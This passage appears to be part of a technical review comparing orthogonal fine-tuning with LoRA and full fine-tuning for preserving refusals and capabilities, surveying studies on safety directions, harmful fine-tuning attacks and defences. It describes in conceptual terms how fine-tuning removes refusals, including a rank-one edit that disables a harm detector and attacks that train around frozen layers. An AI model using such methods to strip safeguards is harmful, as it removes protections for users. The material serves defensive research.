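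*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) compares published base models with their instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. Post-training multiplied the main singular values by a nearly uniform factor and rotated the left and right singular vectors of each matrix in nearly the same way. OFT multiplies by a single orthogonal matrix on the right, which leaves the left singular vectors unchanged, so it generally cannot reproduce this pattern even if the scaling is ignored. Ordinary training already roughly keeps the shape of the spectrum, and OFT differs from it by keeping the spectrum exactly and rotating the singular vectors on only one side.

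If rotation accompanies forgetting, restraining rotation might reduce it. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty to full fine-tuning:

λ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W₀)Vₖ‖²

Here Uₖ and Vₖ contain the k leading singular vectors of the original matrix W₀, with k = 768 by default. For the 60-degree rotation above, a kind of change that OFT does not restrict, the penalty with k = 1 and λ = 1 is (1.5 − 3)² = 2.25.

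After training on mathematics, the penalty raised the average score on six other benchmarks by between 0.1 and 1.6 points for all three models tested. One of the six measured safety. Averaged over four answers per prompt, the safety score rose from 57.8 to 60.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by less than a point for the two Qwen models. But when only one of the four answers had to pass, both Qwen models scored about four points lower with the penalty. The penalty also restrains changes of scale, so these gains do not isolate the effect of rotation.

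### The case for a shared rotation

There is still a good argument that OFT should preserve refusals better than LoRA or full fine-tuning. Since WRx = W(Rx), every row of a matrix receives the same rotated input, so fine-tuning cannot turn the harm detector away from harmful requests without also turning other rows that use the same channels. If the training data include tasks that rely on those other rows, disturbing them raises the loss, which discourages the rotation.

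In the small example, an additive update can cut the detector's response from 3 to 1.5 by changing a single entry. That change has a norm of 1.5 and doesn't affect the second row. The 60-degree rotation produces the same reduction, but its change to the matrix has a norm of 3.16. It also changes the second row's response to (1, 0) from 0 to 0.87 and its response to (0, 1) from 1 to 0.5.

In a real layer, many more rows share each rotation. With blocks of 32 channels, one rotation with 496 free parameters acts on the corresponding segments of all 4096 rows. If useful functions require 30 linearly independent segments to stay fixed, the rotation can act only in the one remaining plane, with one free angle. If they require 31, the rotation has no freedom left. An additive update could still change the detector's row arbitrarily.

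But fine-tuning data only penalise wrong outputs on the training prompts and do not keep any row fixed, so sharing one rotation across rows can work against safety. Suppose the benign data produce only the input (0, 1), and the task requires its output to move from (0, 1) to (−2.6, 0.5). Full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent changes only the second column of W, so the detector's response to (1, 0) stays at 3. A 60-degree rotation fits the benign data equally well but halves that response. The first-step formulas show the same difference in general. For an input x at right angles to every training input, Gx = 0, so full fine-tuning with ΔW = −ηG does not change the response. The rotation's step also contains the term WGᵀWx, which is usually not zero. In real models, harmful and benign prompts produce overlapping vectors and Adam rescales each entry, so neither form separates the two kinds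 of prompt this cleanly.

Later layers can also compensate for an earlier layer's rotation. Suppose one layer passes its input x on unchanged, a harm detector reads the output directly, and a useful function reads it through a matrix B. If fine-tuning rotates the first layer by R and replaces B with BRᵀ, the useful function still receives BRᵀRx = Bx, while the detector receives Rx. Transformers contain many such branches, because each layer's output stays available to all later layers and each matrix has its own rotation. But exact compensation needs special weights. If the first layer is diag(3, 1), for example, no orthogonal factor on B can cancel the 60-degree rotation. He and Cao's matched rotations concern the two sides of each matrix, so they are not evidence that layers compensate for one another.

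Large rotations weaken the argument further because they can break useful functions along with the detector. *ETHER* (Bini, Roth and colleagues, 2024) reports that OFT can diverge substantially from the pretrained model as the multiplying matrix moves further from the identity. The paper's own method uses one Householder reflection, which is always at a Frobenius distance of 2 from the identity, while an unrestricted Cayley rotation at width 4096 can get arbitrarily close to 128.

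Orthogonality is not strictly necessary for the sharing argument, since any matrix that multiplies W on the right acts on all the rows at once. Experimental results differ on how much orthogonality contributes. When Qiu and colleagues removed the constraint from OFT in an image-generation task, the model could not produce realistic images. Bini and colleagues ran a similar experiment, keeping the blocks, starting point and number of trained values the same, and found no significant difference in control or training stability. They attributed OFT's stability to multiplication itself. Neither experiment measured refusals, so the shared-rotation argument remains a plausible prediction about safety.

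### Undoing safety that a rotation installed

The argument concerns later fine-tuning. Safety training that a developer installed by rotation can still be undone. Let W₀ be the matrix before safety training and W₁ = W₀R the matrix after it. Someone who can train every entry can recover W₀ exactly by adding W₀ − W₁ to W₁, and someone who uses an unrestricted rotation can do the same by multiplying W₁ on the right by Rᵀ. If the developer releases the rotation as a separate adapter, a user can leave it out.

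LoRA at rank 8 may be unable to restore W₀, because W₀ − W₁ can have rank 4096. But an attacker who wants harmful answers doesn't need to restore W₀. In the small example, subtracting 3 from one entry turns off the detector, and this rank-one change works whichever form of training created it.

Once an update is merged into the weights, its algebraic form has no further effect. If one developer reaches W₁ through LoRA and another reaches the same W₁ through rotation, they release identical models, and the same later fine-tuning will have the same effect on both. The form of the safety training can matter only if it leads to a different W₁, from which refusals might take more or fewer steps to remove. Reachability alone cannot settle whether that happens, but theories of convergence rates address the question.

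If a provider restricts customers' later updates to orthogonal ones, W₁W₁ᵀ is guaranteed to stay fixed, so customers cannot shorten the detector's row or change its angle to the other rows. They can still rotate all the rows together, and the detector may then miss the requests it once caught.

### Thousands of edits in sequence

Knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model, is a demanding test of the invariants because small changes accumulate. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, applied three additive editing methods to Llama-2-7B. As the edits accumulated, the largest singular value of the edited matrix grew while the smallest barely changed, so the condition number rose and the model's general abilities declined.

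In their explanation, a stored fact is a pair of vectors, a key k and a value v, with Wk = v. They give an upper bound on how far k would have to move to retrieve the same v after an edit. The bound grows with the condition number, so a high condition number allows serious disturbance but doesn't guarantee it. Serious disturbance is also possible with a low condition number, because the bound depends on the size of the edit too and assumes that the edit is small. For a square, invertible W, this assumption requires the product of the condition number and ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, in spectral norms, to be below 1. In the 60-degree example, the product is 3.

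Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, replaced addition with rotation. Their method, MOSE, multiplies the matrix on the left, so it rotates the layer's output and not its input as OFT does. K₀ holds keys for facts to preserve, K_E holds keys for facts to change, and V_E holds the desired new values. MOSE chooses the orthogonal R that minimises

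λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK_E − V_E‖²

This is a Procrustes problem, the task of finding the rotation that best aligns two sets of vectors. One singular value decomposition solves it without gradient descent. R can rotate an output but cannot change its length. If Wk = (3, 0) and the desired value is (0, 4), the closest R can get for this fact alone is (0, 3).

Xu and colleagues plotted the norm and condition number of an edited matrix in Llama-3-8B. Both rose sharply with the additive methods ROME and MEMIT and more slowly with newer additive methods, but stayed flat under orthogonal multiplication. The orthogonal curve came from random rotations that stored no facts. It confirms the theorem, but a model rotated this way would presumably be useless.

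The performance tests used MOSE itself. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B after 4,000 successive edits from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. Reliability is the share of edited facts that the model reproduces, and locality is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same.

| Editing method | Form | Reliability | Locality |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ROME | additive | 0.000 | 0.000 |
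| MEMIT | additive | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| RECT | additive | 0.569 | 0.252 |
| PRUNE (Ma and colleagues) | additive | 0.789 | 0.576 |
| AlphaEdit | additive, protected subspace | 0.902 | 0.783 |
| MOSE | orthogonal | 0.989 | 0.897 |

MOSE also retained 95.73% of general ability, which Xu and colleagues measured with tests of inference, summarisation, question answering and sentiment. They did not test refusals or harmful prompts.

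MOSE did best, but the additive methods differ from one another far more than the best of them differs from MOSE. AlphaEdit, which confines its additions to directions that hardly affect stored knowledge, closes most of the gap between the weaker additive methods and MOSE. Part of MOSE's lead may come from how it chooses layers. It selects a layer for each fact and also edits the two neighbouring layers, and it performed worse when Xu and colleagues made it edit one predetermined layer. The study is good evidence that rotations can accumulate without ruining a model, but weaker evidence that orthogonality explains all of MOSE's advantage.

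### Does the form win, or the optimiser?

A form of update can also do well because of how it interacts with the optimiser, since the same learning rate moves the weights by different amounts in different forms. Adam's first step changes each trained number by about the learning rate η. In full fine-tuning of a 4096 × 4096 matrix, ΔW then has a Frobenius norm of about 4096η. In OFT with blocks of 32, the trained numbers are the 63,488 entries that define the generator. If the entries of W are typically about 0.02 in size and the generator has no special alignment with W, the same step gives ΔW a norm of roughly 900η, less than a quarter as large. If OFT then forgot less, the smaller change in the weights might be the whole reason.

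How a model reaches its final weights can also matter more than the singular values and row angles of those weights. Zhao and colleagues restored both properties in Qwen2.5-7B by making its transformation orthogonal after training, but the model recovered almost none of its lost capability.

A fair comparison would therefore tune the learning rate separately for each form and compare refusals at equal task performance. It would also report the size of ΔW to show whether one form simply changed the weights less. Adding a multiplicative form without the orthogonality constraint, as Bini and colleagues did, would separate the effect of sharing from that of the invariants. Repeating the runs with plain gradient descent would show how much the results depend on Adam.

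## Measurements of where safety sits in the weights

A rotation can preserve every singular value of a weight matrix and still weaken a harm detector. OFT will therefore preserve refusals only if the rotations that fit ordinary task data happen not to affect the inputs and weights that refusals depend on. Some researchers believe that safety depends on a small set of identifiable directions, which a suitable update could avoid. Others have found that safety depends largely on the same directions as ordinary skills, so learning a new task would almost inevitably disturb it.

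### Protecting a few directions

Pruning experiments, which set chosen weights to zero, give one reason to expect identifiable directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a specific 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect.

Several defences try to protect such directions during later fine-tuning. AsFT treats safe models as lying in a narrow basin in weight space. Its alignment direction is the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of a counterpart without safety training. It penalizes updates that depart from this direction. SaLoRA and GuardSpace instead restrict how LoRA's update acts on inputs from safety-related prompts. GuardSpace does this with Zhang and colleagues' projector.

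Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, re-tested AsFT and SaLoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their ASR is an average over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past refusals). After plain LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, ASR was 25.9% and the model solved 36.2% of the test problems. AsFT cut ASR to 5.3%, but the model solved only 19.7%. With SaLoRA the model solved 38.7%, but ASR rose to 30.8%. SaLoRA also had a higher ASR than plain LoRA on three of the five other chat models. Kim and colleagues were comparing both methods with their own and used one learning rate for all the LoRA methods, so better tuning might improve these results. Still, AsFT's low ASR could be explained without a safety direction, because an update that learns less of the task also does less damage to safety.

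Poppi and Lukas found more direct evidence in activation space, the space of the vectors that pass between layers. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), they propose that safety training moves a model only slightly away from the behaviour it learned in a much larger, earlier phase of training, and that later fine-tuning moves it back. They used the model's training history to define a "reversion direction" and compared it with the drift in activations during later fine-tuning. The cosine between the two was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20, whereas random vectors in thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero. At 0.65, the reversion direction accounts for about 42% of the squared length of the drift.

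Blocking movement along the reversion direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% after 100 steps, with little loss of task performance. Movement along this direction therefore contributes to the damage, at least in this setting. But the final cosine was 0.65 without the block and −0.21 with it, so the block left a slight net movement the other way rather than only stopping the drift. Poppi and Lukas also don't claim that this is the only safety direction.

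### Directions shared with ordinary skills

If safety had its own directions in the weights, an update that teaches harmful answers should use them more than an update that teaches mathematics. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly one to seven billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the leading singular vectors of the difference as candidate safety directions. They also derived candidates from base models that they had trained only on safe answers. Then they fine-tuned the safe models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and measured how much of each update lay along the candidates:

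‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where P projects onto the candidate directions. This share grew in proportion to the number of directions, at the same rate for harmful and useful updates, and no faster than for random directions. Neither kind of update favoured the candidates.

The candidate directions did have stronger effects. For both mathematics and harmful updates, keeping only the part that lay along these directions preserved more of the mathematical skill or harmfulness than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training along these directions changes behaviour strongly, whatever it teaches.

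They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. The table shows GSM8K accuracy and harmfulness (on a scale from 1 to 5) when they kept different parts of the resulting update.

| Part of the update kept | Qwen-2.5 3B: accuracy | Harmfulness | Qwen-2.5 7B: accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61% | 1.47 | 74% | 1.30 |
| Along half of all directions, chosen at random | 64% | 1.57 | 75% | 1.48 |
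| Along the leading half of the candidates | 65% | 1.69 | 75% | 1.60 |
| All | 73% | 1.99 | 81% | 1.96 |

In both models, the candidate half accounted for slightly more harmfulness than the random half, for about the same accuracy. This suggests that safety may be somewhat concentrated in the candidate directions, but a difference of 0.12 on a five-point scale is small and far from a clean separation.

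To check for safety directions that the candidates might have missed, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the leading directions of whole updates in pairs. Safety training and harmful fine-tuning have opposite effects on refusals, so if safety had a dedicated subspace, those two updates should overlap most. Instead, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. In the models trained only on safe answers, the safety and mathematics updates overlapped most. Similarly, activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics prompts.

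Harmful and harmless prompts can still be distinguished despite this kind of overlap. For example, the points (2, 1) and (2, −1) span the same plane as (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), but the two pairs differ in the sign of the first coordinate. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to separate harmful from benign prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A random harmful prompt scored above a random benign one at least 95% of the time. After harmful fine-tuning had destroyed the model's refusals, the same probe still ranked such pairs correctly at least 89% of the time.

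Base models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well. The ability to recognise harm thus seems to come from pretraining, and fine-tuning breaks the link between recognition and refusal. Guo and colleagues, who studied benign fine-tuning, reach a similar view and call this link "routing". An update could therefore badly damage safety while leaving the recognition of harm nearly intact.

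### How refusal representations change

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tracked this damage inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They represent refusal at a given layer by k directions, the columns of a matrix B₀, and call the set of their non-negative combinations a refusal cone. For a harmful prompt with hidden vector h, the length of B₀ᵀh measures how strongly the prompt activates the refusal directions. The alignment score is the cosine between h and its projection onto those directions. For example, if the only refusal direction is (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the activation is 3 and the alignment is 0.6. If fine-tuning moves h to (1.5, 4), the activation falls to 1.5 and the alignment to 0.35.

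The refusal directions themselves can also turn. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri extract them again after fine-tuning, as B_t, and compute

drift = 1 − ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖_* / k

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. Drift is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and 1 if they are at right angles. A single direction that turns by 60 degrees has a drift of 0.5. Another measure, interference, is the fraction of the length of a task-driven change in h that falls within the refusal subspace.

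They fine-tuned the model on ten synthetic harmful examples using either LoRA or ReFT, which freezes all the weights and trains small edits to the hidden vectors. With both methods, activation and alignment fell while drift, interference and attack success rate (ASR) rose. ReFT changes no weight matrix, so this pattern is not specific to one form of weight update. Preserving vector length would not prevent it either, since a rotation can take (3, 4) to (0, 5), which removes the first component without changing the length.

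Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's defence, RefusalGuard, provides a better test of causation than curves that move together, which don't establish which change causes the other. It trains ReFT edits on the task while penalising the squared length of their component in the refusal subspace. On Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, ASR after task fine-tuning was comparable to that of the original safe models. This supports protecting refusal directions, although comparisons with LoRA also include any effect of ReFT itself.

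### Curvature and fixed constraints

Springer and colleagues argue that refusals are at risk even if a defender has found the sensitive directions in weight space and the task gradient starts at right angles to them, because the gradient changes direction as the weights change.

They measure the loss of safety by how much less probable the original model's safe answers become. Near the starting weights, a small change Δθ costs about

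½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly each direction of weight change alters the probabilities of answers to safety prompts. The few directions with the largest eigenvalues of F form the sensitive subspace. If it has d dimensions in a weight space of n dimensions, a random update has only about d/n of its squared length there, which is next to nothing in a model with billions of weights.

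But gradient descent does not move at random. Let g be the initial gradient of the task loss and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

Δθ = −tg + ½t²Hg + …

Even if the gradient g has no sensitive part, its product with the Hessian, Hg, can have one. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Only b affects safety, and the task loss is −a − ab. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so training first increases a alone. Once a is above zero, increasing b also reduces the loss, and b grows as about t²/2, reaching 0.005 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2. The safety loss is proportional to b², so it grows as about t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16. Springer and colleagues call this a quartic law and offer it as an explanation for safety failures that appear sudden.

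The law assumes that safety is concentrated in a few sharp directions, that the gradient starts nearly at right angles to them, and that curvature then pushes training into them. The published proof also has a gap, because its lower bound on the safety loss subtracts an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for short times. The law therefore needs a further assumption to control that error.

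Under this argument, the protection a fixed constraint gives depends on how the defender applies it. Checking only that the first step is safe gives no lasting protection. But if the defender removed the b component from every step in the example, b would stay at zero however the task loss curved. A projection applied throughout training fails only if the defender chose the wrong directions or if the sensitive directions turn. Springer and colleagues prove a limit on how fast these directions can turn, but do not prove that they turn far enough to make the projection fail.

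Other measurements disagree about how much fine-tuning changes this geometry. Guo and colleagues found that safety training flattened the Fisher curvature for safety and that benign fine-tuning concentrated it again in the MLP matrices of late layers. A map of sensitive directions made before fine-tuning could therefore be out of date by the end. But *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content, whichever fine-tuning method is used. It interprets the damage as a shift of safety behaviour to less influential regions of the weights.

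Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominated in every module. But if each answer supplies one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of that concentration comes from the small sample. They then scored each update by the same quadratic formula. In full fine-tuning, harmful data and bad professional advice gave higher scores than most benign data. The score did not pick out 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected as dangerous to safety, and with LoRA it did not clearly track harmfulness. The team did not measure Hg, which required too much computation, so the central mechanism remains untested in a language model.

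The same experiments give some evidence that fine-tuning doesn't inevitably damage safety. Llama-3.2-3B had a harmfulness score of 1.11 out of 5 before fine-tuning. The table shows its score after different kinds of training.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 dangerous Alpaca examples | 1.18 | 3.70 |
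| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.89 | 4.51 |

LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning on most of these datasets but more on the last two. On the Qwen model, it did more damage on four of the seven datasets tested. LoRA trained for three passes and full fine-tuning for one, at the same learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the update's form. The results still suggest that the sensitive directions an update reaches depend on the data and the model as well as the method.

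### WSR-Tune: freezing weights in new coordinates

If safety and ordinary skills share many weights, a defender might still separate them better by describing the weights in different coordinates. Kim and colleagues' method, WSR-Tune (weight space reparameterization), uses an orthogonal matrix to change the coordinates.

It first runs the safety-trained model on harmful prompts paired with refusals. For each weight matrix W, the software collects the input vectors as the columns of a matrix H and factors

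HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ

The columns of the orthogonal matrix U are input directions, ordered by how strongly the safety examples use them. The new coordinates are the entries of W̃ = WU, each giving the response of one row of W to one of these directions. For each entry, the software sums the size of the safety loss's gradient over the safety examples, then freezes the 10% of entries with the highest totals in each matrix. Task training changes the remaining entries, and multiplying by Uᵀ returns the result to the original coordinates.

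Suppose a row of weights is (3, 0) and the safety inputs point along (1, 1). The new directions are then (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Freezing the row's coefficient for (1, 1)/√2 keeps the sum of its two original entries at 3, so training could change the row to (2, 1), but its output for (1, 1) would still be 3. If only the first original entry were frozen, training could change the row to (3, −2), and the output would fall to 1. Freezing one coefficient in the new coordinates can therefore protect a combination of many weights while leaving each of them partly free to change. With 10% of the coefficients frozen, the constraints involve 99.9% of the original weights, and 98.2% of the weights can still change.

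WSR-Tune's update is additive, ΔW = ΔW̃Uᵀ, because U stays fixed during training and Uᵀ undoes it afterwards. It is therefore not orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), even though U multiplies W on the same side as OFT's R. With plain gradient descent and nothing frozen, the new coordinates would make no difference, because a step of −ηGU in the new coordinates becomes −ηGUUᵀ = −ηG in the old ones. The benefit must come from the choice of frozen coefficients or from Adam's separate rescaling of each coordinate.

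An ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on GSM8K, compares freezing in the two coordinate systems.

| Method | Average ASR | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.78% | 41.17% |
| Freezing important weights, original coordinates | 9.17% | 40.41% |
| Freezing important weights, new coordinates (WSR-Tune) | 6.90% | 38.99% |

On this model, freezing in the original coordinates accounts for 11.61 of the 13.88 points by which ASR fell, or about 84%, so most of the gain comes from choosing what to freeze. The new coordinates account for the other 2.27 points and lower accuracy by 1.42 points.

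Even the apparent 2.27-point benefit of the new coordinates is uncertain. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with the outputs reordered and some of their signs flipped, ASR was 8.38% instead of 6.90%. These changes don't affect which coefficients have the largest gradients, and Adam treats each coefficient separately, so the two runs should have matched apart from rounding. The 1.48-point difference suggests how much results can vary between runs, and it is not much smaller than the benefit.

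The coordinates seemed to matter more on a separately safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. ASR was 53.84% after full fine-tuning, 33.95% after freezing 10% of the original weights and 14.67% with WSR-Tune, so freezing lowered ASR by about 20 points and changing coordinates lowered it by another 19. Freezing half of the original weights still left ASR at 18.43%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing 1% of the new coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%, with an ASR of 6.82%. This is evidence that safety is somewhat concentrated in weight space when the weights are expressed in suitable coordinates.

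The separation is only partial, though. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the inputs' squared length fell in the frozen directions, using prompts not used to build the coordinates. In the original coordinates, the share was 32.1% for safety prompts and 28.7% for mathematics, a ratio of 1.12. The new coordinates raised these to 53.0% and 35.9%, a ratio of 1.48. Over a third of the mathematics inputs' squared length therefore still lies in directions that the method protects for safety. This agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding of shared directions, but a defence could still exploit the uneven overlap.

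Fine-tuning did less damage to safety in newer models. WSR-Tune reduced ASR from 9.28% to 5.62% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 5.37% to 4.99% on Gemma-2-9B. Full fine-tuning had almost no effect on how often any of these chat models refused plain harmful requests, so the differences mainly concern resistance to jailbreaks. Kim and colleagues did not include OFT in their comparison.

### Damage that moves elsewhere

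Those experiments used only benign training data. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker deliberately trains around the protected weights.

They first located the damage in six models fine-tuned with LoRA on 100 harmful examples. One layer at a time, they replaced the damaged model's hidden vectors with the original model's and let the later, damaged layers finish the answer. Refusal returned abruptly at a certain depth, which was layer 15 of 32 in one Llama-3.1-8B comparison. A defender might conclude that protecting the layers up to about that depth would preserve refusals.

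Freezing the lower layers did not preserve refusal. Lee and colleagues froze the bottom 18 of Llama's 32 layers and repeated the fine-tuning attack on the rest. The model then refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before the attack. The depth at which the original hidden vectors restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Freezing also failed on the other five models, and on Llama, full fine-tuning gave the same result as LoRA.

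Freezing the layers did reduce the number of answers that an automatic judge rated unsafe, compared with the unrestricted attack. Many of the safe answers contained warnings but didn't match a standard refusal. Freezing also helped when there was little harmful data. Llama kept refusing after ten harmful examples but not after 25. When 5% of a training set was harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing may therefore help a customer who includes a few harmful examples by accident, although a deliberate attacker can overcome it.

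The update's directions were just as easy to change. After short fine-tuning of only the attention matrices, removing the update's two largest singular directions restored refusal on four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, this repair failed when an attacker spread the update over more directions. The location of damage after one attack is therefore weak evidence of where damage must appear after another.

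### What a rotation leaves unchanged

The evidence suggests that safety is concentrated enough in the weights that freezing a few well-chosen coefficients helps preserve it during fine-tuning on benign data. But safety shares directions with ordinary skills, and training can affect it in several ways. Fine-tuning changes the weights along whichever directions most easily reduce the training loss within the update's algebraic form, and some of these will usually affect safety. Springer and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues measured weights from full fine-tuning and LoRA, so any conclusion about how OFT uses sensitive directions is inferred from its algebra.

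That algebra gives no sign that OFT would avoid them. From the Cayley formula,

R − I = 2Q(I − Q)⁻¹

so R leaves an input x unchanged only if Qx = 0. Almost every skew-symmetric matrix of even size is invertible, and then only x = 0 qualifies. With blocks of 32, a trained rotation will therefore generally move every input, including those that harmful requests produce. If W is invertible, the layer's output for every input changes too. Rank-8 LoRA acts on only eight input directions, so it could miss harmful requests entirely. A rotation generally cannot, though a small one may affect them less than a large LoRA update would.

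A rotation also introduces curvature through its algebraic form, separate from any curvature in the task loss. When R turns the plane by an angle θ, the small harm detector's response to (1, 0) is 3 cos θ, which is about 3 − 1.5θ² for small θ in radians. The response has no first-order change, so the rotation would look harmless in a test of the first training step. But the response falls by 0.05 at 10 degrees and by 0.18 at 20 degrees. An additive update that continued in the direction of that first step would never change this response.

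A designer could make an orthogonal update avoid chosen directions. If the columns of V are the protected directions, replacing the generator Q with

(I − VVᵀ)Q(I − VVᵀ)

keeps it skew-symmetric and makes it send every protected direction to zero. The resulting R is still orthogonal and leaves those directions unchanged. This works for an unrestricted rotation, but, as in the shared-rotation argument, about 30 protected directions leave blocks of 32 almost no freedom. An additive update that protects 30 input directions in the same matrix can still use the other 4,066.

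## Experiments on how much capability each form costs

Researchers still largely infer from OFT's algebra whether it preserves refusals, but they have directly measured how well it preserves other abilities. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with OFT, LoRA and eight other parameter-efficient methods, which train few parameters, and measured what the model learned and forgot with each.

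### OFT and LoRA at matched budgets

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on either 50,000 mathematics examples or 23,000 medical ones. The target score is the average accuracy on three mathematics tests or eleven medical ones. The general score averages IFEval (following precise instructions), Natural Questions (factual knowledge) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning). The table shows how many points Qwen2.5-7B gained or lost, with OFT and LoRA paired by parameter budget.

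| Form | Trained values | Mathematics: target | Mathematics: general | Medicine: target | Medicine: general |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.61 billion | +15.33 | −12.74 | +7.27 | −12.56 |
| OFT, b = 16 | 8.49 million | +7.03 | −4.39 | −0.19 | −1.88 |
| LoRA, r = 4 | 10.09 million | +7.03 | −5.31 | +0.76 | −10.55 |
| OFT, b = 32 | 17.55 million | +11.63 | −2.60 | +2.27 | −4.57 |
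| LoRA, r = 8 | 20.19 million | +7.17 | −7.75 | +1.55 | −10.91 |
| OFT, b = 64 | 35.68 million | +10.93 | −11.00 | +3.11 | −7.86 |
| LoRA, r = 16 | 40.37 million | +9.57 | −12.06 | +1.51 | −12.11 |
| OFT, b = 128 | 71.92 million | +12.47 | −9.99 | +6.04 | −10.08 |
| LoRA, r = 32 | 80.74 million | +10.07 | −8.76 | +3.12 | −11.47 |

With blocks of 32, OFT learned more mathematics than rank-8 LoRA and lost a third as much general ability. The results at the other budgets were less clear. At the smallest budget, the two forms gained the same amount in mathematics, and their losses differed by less than a point. OFT with blocks of 64 lost 11.00 points, nearly as much as LoRA, and at the largest budget OFT lost more than LoRA. In medicine, OFT always forgot less, but its advantage shrank from 8.7 points at the smallest budget to 1.4 at the largest.

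Most of the sudden loss at block size 64 comes from one test, Natural Questions, where the score fell from 24.7% with blocks of 32 to 2.8% with blocks of 64. The other two general scores fell by only one or two points. LoRA's score on Natural Questions also varied erratically, from 16.7% at rank 8 to 3.8% at rank 16 and 13.8% at rank 32. On six other benchmarks, including programming and common sense, the model with blocks of 64 averaged slightly higher than the one with blocks of 32. The steadiest difference between the forms was on IFEval, where OFT scored between 2.5 and 6.6 points higher than LoRA at every budget after mathematics training.

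Some of this "forgetting" may reflect a change in how the models answer rather than a loss of knowledge. The training examples allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments), but the general tests used a context length of 1,024, so a model that had learned to reason at length could run out of room. Results on WinoGrande, one of the additional benchmarks, also suggest a problem with the answers. Each question has two options, so a model that had only lost the relevant knowledge would score about 50% by guessing. After training on mathematics, the Llama model scored 12.7% with full fine-tuning, 12.2% with rank-8 LoRA and 22.9% with OFT in blocks of 16.

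Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost a lot of general ability under every form in the next table, which gives scores instead of changes. OFT and LoRA again train a similar number of values, about 12 million each.

| Form | Mathematics | General, after mathematics | Medicine | General, after medicine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 27.80 | 53.03 | 41.44 | 53.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 33.90 | 39.83 | 44.26 | 26.03 |
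| OFT, b = 32 | 30.60 | 40.73 | 39.50 | 40.50 |
| LoRA, r = 8 | 24.07 | 36.57 | 38.34 | 27.99 |
| IA³ | 29.70 | 45.72 | 39.13 | 45.67 |

OFT beat LoRA in all four columns, but it lost over 12 points of general ability while gaining less than 3 in mathematics, and its medical score fell. IA³, which is multiplicative but does not preserve the singular values, came within a point of OFT on both targets and lost less general ability, though it trains under a million values. On Qwen, however, training IA³ on medicine lowered its medical score from 46.4 to 30.1.

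Small differences in the Llama results mean little, because the detailed results list two general scores for the same unmodified model, 53.03 and 56.76. Most of that gap comes from its BIG-Bench Hard score, which differed by nearly ten points.

Methods that share the additive form also differed widely. PiSSA is a version of LoRA that starts from the leading singular directions of W. When Qwen was fine-tuned on mathematics at the same rank and budget, PiSSA lost 22.19 points of general ability and LoRA lost 7.75. KeepLoRA, which keeps its additions away from those leading directions, lost only 3.22 points while gaining 5.23 in mathematics. VeRA, which trains scaling vectors around fixed random matrices, gained 4.13 points in mathematics and lost no general ability. The spread within the additive form is much larger than the gap between OFT and LoRA. Tuning may explain part of this spread,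 because Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all the parameter-efficient methods and ran each experiment once.

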